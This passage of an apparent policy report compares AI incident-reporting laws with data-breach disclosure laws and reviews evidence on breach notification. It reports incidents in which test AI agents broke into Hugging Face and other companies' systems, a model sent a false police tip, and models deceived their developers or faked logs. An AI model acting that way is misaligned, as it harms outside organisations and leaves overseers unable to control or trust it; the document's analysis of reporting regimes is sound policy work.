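The American texts each require only one of these dates. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require the date of the incident, while H.R. 9477 requires the date or approximate period of discovery. A developer might mention the other date in its description, but it doesn't have to.

Members of Congress have had to pursue the question by letter. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar concerns the separate cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The lawmakers ask whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. They had already asked in August about unusual activity, and they write that Anthropic's reply did not address it.

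### What the report must contain

A developer could satisfy California's four requirements in four sentences. For the Philadelphia tip, it would give the date, explain why the event qualified, state that a model had sent a false tip to a police website, and say that this happened during internal use. The report would not have to identify the model or mention that its instructions had banned purchases and logins but not form submissions. That gap in the instructions is probably the most useful fact for other developers whose agents use the web.

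Dixon and Frase proposed a fuller template in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (CSET, January 2025). They want a report to cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the context of the incident. California's items cover the type of incident and a little of the context. The developer decides how much of the rest to include in its "short and plain statement".

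The U.S. House bill, H.R. 9477, comes closer to the template. It would require a developer to describe any known or suspected attacker, security flaw, safeguard failure or other cause, and the implications for national security or public safety. The EU's Code goes further. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, signatories must report a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and an analysis of the root cause. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years.

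A short form lets developers report quickly. Nobody could complete a sound root-cause analysis in 72 hours, and a company that had to try would either guess or delay admitting that it had a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The weakness of the state laws is that they don't require a follow-up. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it can comply by sending four sentences on the third day and nothing after that.

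H.R. 9477 and the EU Code avoid this by making follow-up compulsory. Under the Code, an incident that took six months to resolve would require an initial report, about six updates and a final report. That is a real burden, but it falls on some of the world's best-funded companies, and only after a serious incident. New York could move toward compulsory follow-up without new legislation, because its office may consider requiring further information after an incident. Cooley notes that California's law does not give its agency a similar power to make rules.

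None of these short forms suits a string of small failures. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of the California and EU rules, which found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too minor to report. The 20 visa applications that another Anthropic model sent to the State Department are an example. Each was minor by itself, but 19 in a single month suggest a fault that nobody had noticed.

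### Which developers and models

The state laws apply to developers whose models reach a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, counting fine-tuning and other substantial modifications as well as the original training. They also cover a developer that has only begun to train a model of that size, so a company may have to report on a system it has never released. California and New York also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, developers submit these summaries through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

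In New York and California, a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but New York's penalty clause covers only large ones, and California's is similar. A start-up that had raised billions and trained a frontier model but had no revenue would therefore have to report incidents, yet would face no fine under these clauses for failing to.

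The FRONTIER Act would close this gap. Its penalty for not reporting would apply to every frontier developer. A company with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years would also count as large if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. The bill would also broaden what must be reported to include stolen model weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

Modified open-weight models are harder to deal with, because anyone can download one, retrain it and run it on their own machines, where the original developer can't see what it does. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them. Most probably wouldn't be covered, because the law's definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power the company itself has used. That leaves only the original developer to report an incident, and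 it may first learn of the incident from news coverage.

Governor Hochul said in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The amending act does not include that sentence. H.R. 9477 would instead put the reporting duty on the company that modified the model, if the changes brought it up to a threshold set by the Secretary of Commerce.

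In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that computing power is the wrong test. They think an agent's danger depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it can reach. They cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also note that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Because the original developers of open models can't observe most of this activity, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole supply chain.

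Their evidence shows what smaller models can do and how widely people use agents, but not how often those agents cause harm, which nobody knows without reports. Their summary also describes parts of New York's law that the amendments removed, such as the audits. The criticism of compute thresholds still applies, and the amendments strengthen it. Cooley notes that the original law also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more powerful one, and that the final law does not.

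The Philadelphia tip gives their argument some support, because Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models, may well fall below the threshold. In that case, California would only have "encouraged" a report, however serious the consequences.

Rules elsewhere already reach further down the supply chain. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that any binding duties mostly fall on organisations that use or supply AI applications, under rules written for other purposes. In Europe, the reporting period in Article 73 can start when the organisation using a high-risk system becomes aware of an incident, even if the provider has not noticed it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, as the Future of Life Institute describes them, require service providers to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. These rules mainly aim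 to control information, but they apply regardless of computing power.

The main objection to requiring reports from makers of agent tools is cost. Few companies train frontier models, and most of them have legal departments. If the makers of 200,000 agent tools each filed one report a year, and an official could read ten a day, New York would need about 90 full-time officials to read them. The state plans to fund its office by charging large frontier developers, so it would have to either charge small software makers too or make the large companies pay for reading everyone else's reports. Volunteers who maintain free tools also often don't know what people do with them, so requiring them to report might produce very little information.

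Matias and Zhang partly accept this, since they call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A sensible compromise would extend the duty only to organisations that give agents consequential powers, such as making payments or handling medical records, and let them use a short form. The public can already report incidents in California and will be able to in New York, but neither state's office has to review these reports.

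### Enforcement so far

The daily penalties in the two federal bills would make delay expensive. A developer that filed 30 days late could owe up to $60 million under H.R. 9477 and up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. In New York, the same delay would probably count as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first offence. That is a small amount for a company that spends billions on training, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the attorney general might matter more than the fine.

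Most of these figures do not apply yet, because neither bill is law and the duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. The pressure on developers this autumn has instead come from the White House and the EU.

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". In its full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, the force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies and said it expected them to "honor their obligations", but it cited no statute. According to ABC News, President Trump had described the self-policing agreement that company leaders signed in September as "morally binding".

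The statement doesn't define whether "immediately" runs from the event, its discovery or the end of an investigation, so the demand may not be stricter than a 72-hour deadline. According to Hoefer, the task force later used its first formal meeting to put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Until that process exists, companies have no standard form or defined deadline for their reports. They may well comply anyway, since the task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency they are unlikely to want to antagonize.

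The European Commission has firmer legal powers. It can fine providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month (also covered by Reuters).

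Such a case could produce the first large fine connected with an AI incident, but it might not test the reporting deadlines. The Commission asked about containment, and OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority, which could give the companies a defence.

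## How breach-disclosure laws work, and where AI incidents differ

When OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, it was reporting a break-in at another company. Older cybersecurity laws rarely require that. They require the organisation that lost the data to report the loss, and leave the police to deal with whoever caused it. These laws differ mainly in who must be notified: the people affected, a regulator, investors or the public.

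### Notices to the people affected

California passed the first breach-disclosure law, SB 1386, in 2002. A business that keeps computerised personal information about Californians must tell them when an unauthorised person has acquired it, or when the business reasonably believes that one has. The law originally covered a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a bank or card number and the code needed to use it. Legislators have since added other data, including medical information and online logins. The first version prohibited unreasonable delay but set no deadline. Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 days to notify people.

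By 2018 all the other states had laws too, usually built around a similar list of personal data types. These lists leave out plenty of sensitive material. California's original law, for example, would have been triggered by the theft of a customer's name and driver's licence number, but not of their letters to a divorce lawyer. However, a junior employee can check a list in an afternoon, without having to judge something as difficult as catastrophic risk.

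Most state laws exempt encrypted data unless the thief also got the key. A company that loses an encrypted laptop therefore doesn't have to notify anyone, which gives companies a good reason to encrypt. Many states also have a risk-of-harm test, which lets a company skip notification if it investigates and concludes that misuse is unlikely. Florida requires the company to consult law enforcement first and keep its reasoning in writing for five years. California has no such test. The test spares people pointless warnings, but it leaves the decision to a company that disclosure would embarrass.

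### Notices to regulators

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it would protect letters to a divorce lawyer. Article 33 applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected, but only if the risk to them is high. A lost hard drive with strong encryption might require neither notice, a leaked staff phone list might require only the first, and leaked psychiatric records would require both.

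Controllers can report a breach before they understand it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face breach, explains that the time limit for reporting starts when a controller becomes aware of the breach, and that the controller can send the remaining details in phases. European regulators treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

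AI developers already have to follow these rules for the data they hold. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report a breach of personal data in ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI's GDPR fine signals for Canadian organizations* (Raissi, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal. The fine also covered the company's use of personal data in training and its weak protection of minors, so the total doesn't show how large the fine would have been for the failure to report alone.

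The EU's NIS2 directive protects services, whether or not a breach involves personal data. It applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident can be significant if it was merely capable of causing severe disruption, so NIS2 covers some events that the AI laws would treat as near misses.

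Congress passed a similar law for critical infrastructure in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Its reporting requirements haven't taken effect yet. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concern over the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, which happened when the government relied on voluntary reports. Operators would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

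The duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

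H.R. 9477 could face a similar delay because it also leaves essential details to regulations. CIRCIA had broad support and covered a fairly familiar subject, yet more than four years after it passed, no power company or hospital has had to file a report under it. Mascellino notes that many comments on CISA's draft asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer fit with other federal rules. AI developers would probably ask for the same things.

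### Notices to investors and the public

American listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of the form. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material.

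It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but a company that needs three weeks to work out its losses can file almost a month after discovering the breach. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would help another attacker.

Breach disclosure is most public in health care. Under a 2009 federal law, hospitals and insurers must tell patients about a breach of unencrypted health records within 60 days of discovering it. A contractor that has a breach must tell the hospital or insurer it works for, which then tells the patients. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital or insurer must also tell the Department of Health and Human Services, which must name the organisation on a public website. Each entry gives the number of people affected, the date of the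 report, the type of breach and where the records were, such as on a laptop or an email server. Organisations report smaller breaches once a year, and the department doesn't list those.

Publication is automatic, whether or not an official finds that the hospital did anything wrong, and the hospital can't negotiate its removal from the list. So a clinic that lost 600 records to a burglar gets the same kind of entry as one that left 600 records on an open web page. The list also doesn't show how many patients each organisation has, which makes large hospital chains look worse than small practices. Still, anyone can look up a named organisation and see what it reported, whereas New York and Illinois will give the public only anonymised totals of AI incidents.

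### Five differences from the AI laws

| | Breach-disclosure laws | AI incident laws |
|---|---|---|
| What is harmed | Personal data, essential services or a company's value | Mainly life and health; sometimes human control of a model |
| Who must report | The organisation that suffered the breach | The developer of the model |
| Can officials count the events? | Usually, in people or records | Only after agreeing on a unit |
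| Is there an identifiable victim? | Usually | Sometimes nobody outside the developer |
| What can the recipient do? | Change a password, sell shares, open an investigation | Warn others or investigate, if it has the power and the expertise |

The most important difference is who must report. Breach laws were developed when the intruder was normally a thief who would not report the theft, so the duty fell on the organisation that held the records, which at least knew whose they were. When an AI agent breaks in, the party behind it may be a well-known company with lawyers and detailed logs, and it may be the only party that can stop the agent from doing the same thing to somebody else. That is a good reason to require the developer to report, but the victim should still have to report too, because it knows what the agent took.

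The harm in a breach is also easier to establish. Investigators can often tell from server logs whether somebody copied a file, but to decide whether a model deceived its developer, they have to judge what the model was doing and why. McGregor therefore advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, labelled as such, because governments already know how to coordinate security data and companies object less to sharing it than to documenting harm. This is a sensible first step. It would cover the Hugging Face breach but not Grok's antisemitic posts, and probably not the visa applications, because neither involved a break-in.

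AI incidents are hard to count consistently. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). An official could reasonably record one incident, because a single test led to all of it, or five, because the agents entered five services. If one company reported one incident and a competitor reported five for the same behaviour, a ranking based on the totals would reflect how they counted rather than how their systems behaved.

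Breach laws have a milder version of this problem. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* describes the 2023 attack on CTS, a technology supplier to British law firms, which disrupted between 80 and 200 firms and could count as one breach or as many as 200. An official can instead count the people whose data the thieves took, as the American health department does. There is no comparable unit for a model that hid its actions from its developer. Counting the people harmed would work for incidents that cause injuries, but the count would be zero for most of the control incidents of 2026.

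Victims can also discover a breach that the company responsible hasn't disclosed. If a company loses a customer's card number and says nothing, the customer may still notice strange payments, and the bank may trace them back to the company. Similarly, KQED reported that Hugging Face shut the agents out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. When a model deceives only its own developer, there is no outside victim to notice.

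People who receive a breach notice can usually act on it themselves, by changing a password or asking a credit bureau to freeze their file. A state emergency office that learns of a deceptive model has no obvious next step. It could warn other developers, but only if its staff understood the report and the law allowed them to share it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators could often act on reports of harm from AI under powers they already have. That would work well for a faulty medical chatbot, which health regulators could investigate. It's harder to say which existing agency would deal with an unreleased model that fakes its own logs.

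### The Hugging Face breach under cybersecurity law

The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday 13 July. It announced the breach that Thursday without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was affected. The companies learned who was responsible four days later, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

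The GDPR almost certainly applies to Hugging Face, an American company, because it has an office in Paris and many European users. As HSF Kramer points out, the GDPR defines a breach by the failure of security and its consequences, and the definition includes accidents, so the absence of a human attacker makes no difference. Criminal law is harder to apply. The main British hacking offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended such access.

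Whether breach-disclosure laws apply depends on whether the agents reached personal data. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and said it was still checking for effects on customers. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content involved was solutions to hacking challenges, in five datasets. Such solutions aren't personal data unless they identify the people who wrote them.

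But Dubach warns against treating the five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, because the figure covers only customers' content. The agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. If the agents used these to read staff conversations, they saw personal data, since employees have the same rights as customers. Hugging Face would then have had to notify a European regulator unless it judged that the staff faced no real risk. If it became aware of this on the Monday, the 72-hour notification period ended on the Thursday, four days before anyone knew whose agents they were. According to Legal IT Insider, the victim's main difficulty is that it may have to make decisions with legal consequences before it can get the facts.

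In an earlier breach, in 2024, intruders may have obtained the passwords and keys that Hugging Face's members stored on its Spaces service. The company reported that breach to data protection authorities as well as the police, according to Gülen's *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (2024). Its July 2026 notice mentions only law enforcement. That may mean the company had found no personal data, but its assessment wasn't finished, and companies don't have to announce that they have notified a regulator.

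**Hugging Face and NIS2.** NIS2 applies to Hugging Face only if its hosting counts as a cloud service or falls into another covered sector. If it does, an intrusion that took over a server and spread through internal systems could well qualify as significant, even without lasting disruption. The early warning would have been due on Tuesday 14 July, and Hugging Face would have had to indicate in it, where applicable, whether it suspected an unlawful or malicious act. It could honestly have answered yes that day, but would have had reason to reconsider a week later.

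In the Hugging Face case, US state laws would require notification letters only if the agents took the types of personal information those laws list, and the public findings don't mention any. The stolen credentials were for Hugging Face's own services, not customer logins. California's law also refers to acquisition by an "unauthorized person", and a lawyer might argue that an AI agent isn't one. That would be a weak defence, since OpenAI is a legal person and its agents were working on its behalf.

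The health department's rules would apply only if the affected systems held patient records that Hugging Face handled for a hospital or insurer. Item 1.05 applies only to companies that file reports with the SEC, and Hugging Face is private. In July, CIRCIA did not require anyone to report incidents. So Hugging Face, the victim of the year's best-known AI incident, quite possibly had no duty under American law to report it to anyone.

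None of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't hold the data that its agents took. *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, asks whether a company is responsible if its AI system causes a breach at another company's facility. It may well be responsible under ordinary negligence law, but that would mean paying damages after a lawsuit, not sending a notice within 72 hours. The article quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs that a lab's test imposes on outsiders "a classic externality". Breach law adds to those costs by leaving the victim to send any required notices.

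Under the GDPR, OpenAI would have had to report its own agents' access to its research cluster if the cluster held personal data about Europeans and the access created a risk for them. OpenAI found that customers' data was unaffected, but the agents could still have accessed information about staff or personal details in training data.

CISA's new voluntary form shows how poorly existing categories fit AI incidents. According to Mascellino, organisations use it to report whether the cause was hacking, malware, an insider or someone who tricked the staff. Hugging Face could easily choose hacking, but OpenAI would have to decide whether to classify its own agent as a hacker, an insider or both.

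Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test could continue. Under a rule like CIRCIA's, which requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a serious intrusion has occurred, a report might have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The alert probably would not have started the GDPR's reporting period, because there was no sign yet that the agents had reached personal data.

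Unlike the GDPR and NIS2, the EU's AI Act puts a duty on the provider of the model. HSF Kramer notes that this duty depends on the consequences of the incident, which investigators were still establishing in July. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the American state AI laws required anything. Each company might therefore not have had to report, one because the agents took a kind of data that didn't trigger the requirement and the other because nobody was injured.

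This gap is serious because each company held facts that the other needed. Hugging Face knew what the agents had done on its servers, and OpenAI knew which models they were and what task it had given them. Thompson Coburn (2026), another law firm, observes that the two had to combine their information to understand the whole event. A law that required only one of them to report would have produced an incomplete explanation.

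The problem is clearer with the four other services. OpenAI said it would notify their owners directly, according to Forlini, but breach law didn't require it to. An owner that hadn't noticed the intrusion had no reporting duty until it found out, perhaps from OpenAI's message. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the owner's customers might never have heard about the intrusion. Breach laws already solve a similar problem with suppliers by requiring a company that stores data for another business to tell that business promptly about a breach, so that the business can carry out its own duties. Requiring AI developers to tell any organisation that their agents have entered would extend the same idea, and developers would need to do little more than send an email.

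### An AI item on Form 8-K

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law for AI incidents. A new Form 8-K item, modelled on Item 1.05, would cover AI failures that meaningfully affect a company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. A new section in the annual report would cover how the company manages AI. The paper also calls for SEC guidance on what is material, including important changes to a model's safety guardrails.

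Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Using a small language model, they classified the filings that had enough text as positive (4,952), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Most of the filings concerned business matters such as partnerships and financial results, and few mentioned safety.

This is weaker evidence of a disclosure gap than it looks, because companies sign far more AI contracts than they suffer serious AI failures. Two-thirds of the filings could be good news even if nobody was hiding anything. To find a gap, researchers would have to start with known AI failures at listed companies and check how many led to a filing. The finding that companies often put AI news under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all, is more useful. It suggests that they don't know where such events belong, and a dedicated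 item would fix that.

The proposal has advantages over the AI laws. An 8-K is public and names the company, so outsiders could compare companies from the filings. The item would also cover banks, insurers and shops that use AI, whereas the state laws cover only the developers of the largest models.

A materiality test can cover events that have not yet hurt anyone. American courts consider both the probability of an event and its size, so a 1% chance of losing $20 billion can matter as much to investors as a certain loss of $200 million. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July, it would have had trouble arguing that the Hugging Face breach was immaterial, because the company delayed its most advanced training runs and locked away a prototype. If it had decided on 21 July that the breach was material, it would have had to file by 27 July. California, by contrast, decided that the breach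 did not have to be reported.

But investors care about harm to the company, and most of the harm from an AI incident may fall on other people. The false tip to the Philadelphia police could have wasted a week of a detective's time without affecting Anthropic's revenue. The 27 June alert had no visible effect on OpenAI's customers or finances either, so a materiality test would probably have required no disclosure at the one point when a warning might have protected Hugging Face.

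This problem is worse with larger companies. A failure that costs $50 million is material to a company with $200 million in revenue but probably not to one with $200 billion. The largest developers would therefore have the highest threshold for reporting, even though their models reach the most people. A score based on these filings would favour them for the same reason. Strauss and colleagues present the focus on business effects as an advantage over what they call arbitrary technical thresholds. It is an advantage for protecting investors, but revenue is hardly a less arbitrary basis than computing power for protecting the public.

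The proposal also depends on developers being public companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when it appeared. A private company must still avoid defrauding its investors, but it doesn't file 8-Ks. Large companies used to find it harder to avoid these filings, because American law required a company with 500 shareholders of record to register with the SEC. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (people or institutions that meet income or wealth requirements). It also stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay.

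A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to pool investors' money, counts as one shareholder. Ten such vehicles with 300 investors each would add only ten shareholders to the count, although 3,000 people had invested. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to count the people behind each vehicle, narrow the exemption for employees, and make a company register once it has raised a set amount privately, such as $1 billion over its lifetime.

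Those changes would affect every large private company in the country, including many that have nothing to do with AI, and would require them to file full financial reports as well as incident notices. Congress could reach private AI developers more directly by basing the reporting duty on what they build, as H.R. 9477 and the FRONTIER Act do. The 8-K item would be more useful as an additional requirement for listed companies, including any developer that goes public, since they have to file 8-Ks anyway.

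Listed investors such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, would be a poor substitute in the meantime. They would have to file only if they learned of an incident at the developer and it was material to their own much larger businesses.

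## What breach-disclosure laws achieved

Researchers have studied breach-disclosure laws for nearly twenty years and still disagree about how well they work. In theory, the laws can help in three ways. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by cancelling a bank card. Customers and investors can punish the company by leaving or selling their shares. Companies can improve their security to avoid having to send notices. The evidence suggests that the laws reduced identity theft modestly, at least in the early years, but there is little sign that customers punish companies much.

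### Identity theft after the laws passed

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average, based on complaints that people in all 50 states made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. A draft of the paper estimated the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

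Because the laws took effect at different times, the researchers could compare states that had just adopted one with states that hadn't. California's law came first, eight states followed in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and five still had none at the end of 2009. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown little about the laws' effect, because identity theft reports were rising across the country.

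*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives a simple example of the method. Between 2006 and 2007, reports per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado, which had adopted a notification law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which hadn't. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people.

When many states adopt laws on different dates, a recession or a new type of scam can't easily explain the result, because it would affect states without laws too. But this comparison can't rule out other changes in the same states at the same time. Romanosky and colleagues accounted for some of these by controlling for laws that let people freeze their credit files and for the number of newspaper stories about identity theft, since publicity might make people report more. They also checked that states with more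 identity theft had not passed laws sooner. They could not fully account for benefits that spilled over into other states. If a national retailer improved its security because of California's law, its customers in New Mexico, which had no such law, benefited too. That would make the laws look less effective than they were.

The result is rather fragile. The researchers found no significant effect in their 2008 version of the study, which used data up to 2006. When they measured reports per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the estimate fell to about 4% and was only marginally significant. They also describe the result as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but they calculated it from all identity theft reports. If breaches cause 30% of identity theft and the laws affect only that part, breach-related theft must have fallen by nearly a fifth, which is a lot to expect from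 a letter that many people ignore.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, extended the period to 2019. They also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant effect over the full 15 years. Using breach data collected by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, they found that the laws had no significant effect on the number of breaches or stolen records, whether the cause was a hacker or a careless employee.

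Vaaler and Greenwood call these results "precisely estimated", which is too strong. Their estimates for laws that require notice to individuals are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 21% rise in the number of breaches. If such a law prevented one breach in ten, they could easily have missed the effect.

Breach counts are also hard to compare before and after a disclosure law because, as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, the law brings hidden breaches into the open. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and companies disclose 40 of them. After a law passes, there are 80 breaches and companies disclose 60. The official count has risen by half although breaches have fallen by a fifth. Vaaler and Greenwood tried leaving out records from state attorneys general and still found no effect. That reduces the problem, but journalists are also more likely to notice companies that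 must write to their customers. The first yearly totals of AI incidents from New York and Illinois will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

Kesari used FTC data up to 2020 to study which parts of the laws matter. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" state, a mix of states without the provision, weighted so that its identity theft reports followed a similar path to the real state's before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two states' reports after adoption.

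| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notices | −9.3% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data and the key | −11.5% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

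These averages hide large differences between states. Some states had more identity theft after adopting provisions that seemed to reduce it elsewhere. A state can also add several provisions at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Kesari notes that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff reached the opposite conclusion on time limits, encryption and the low-risk exemption. Both studies found that notifying regulators and credit-reporting agencies reduced identity theft, so those estimates deserve more confidence.

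The regulator result offers only limited support for AI laws, which send reports to government offices, because victims in these states already received letters as well. Kesari did not test a law that notifies only the government.

### Warning the victims

A breach notice protects people only if they read it and act on it. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of American adults by the research organisation RAND. About a quarter had received a notice in the previous year, according to RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016). Of those who had ever received one, 62% said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring.

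Surveys probably overstate how much people do after a breach. Romanosky and colleagues report that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free monitoring. They also cite an FTC survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Part of the reason may be that few of the letters explained which data the thief had taken.

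Another possible reason is notification fatigue, where people receive so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Romanosky and colleagues suggest it because they found a significant fall in identity theft a year after a law took effect, but not after 18 months. However, the estimated falls were 3.1% and 2.4%, too small a difference to show fatigue. Kesari's result fits the idea better. Identity theft reports rose when companies also had to send letters about low-risk breaches. The extra letters may instead have prompted more people to report thefts that would have happened anyway, though Kesari doubts this. Neither study measured whether people read their letters.

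Warnings have some value for people who act on them. Romanosky and colleagues cite an industry survey in which losses were 21% lower when people discovered the theft within a week. This could partly explain why fixed time limits seem to help.

For AI, warnings would work best when an incident has an identifiable victim who can still limit the damage. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered can change its passwords, and a patient who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice can see a doctor. Organisations may use warnings better than individuals, because many have staff whose job is to respond. Kesari similarly suggests that notices to regulators and credit agencies work because they have more expertise and resources than the average consumer.

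When a model deceives only its own developer, the closest equivalent to a breach victim is another developer whose models might behave similarly. That developer could check its logs and fix the same weakness, but only if the warning it received explained how the failure happened. California's short form does not require that explanation. Officials should also be careful about warning developers every time a model cheats on a test, since engineers can get notification fatigue too.

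### Punishment by customers and investors

In the RAND survey, only 11% of people who had received a breach notice said they stopped dealing with the company. When Ablon and colleagues asked what would satisfy people most, 68% chose steps to prevent another breach, 64% free credit monitoring and 63% immediate notice, all ahead of financial compensation for the inconvenience.

In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied customers' behavior rather than their stated views. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. The researchers used debit card payments from a large bank to track 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 that had no Lowe's that close. If angry customers were switching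 to Lowe's, the first group should have lost more business.

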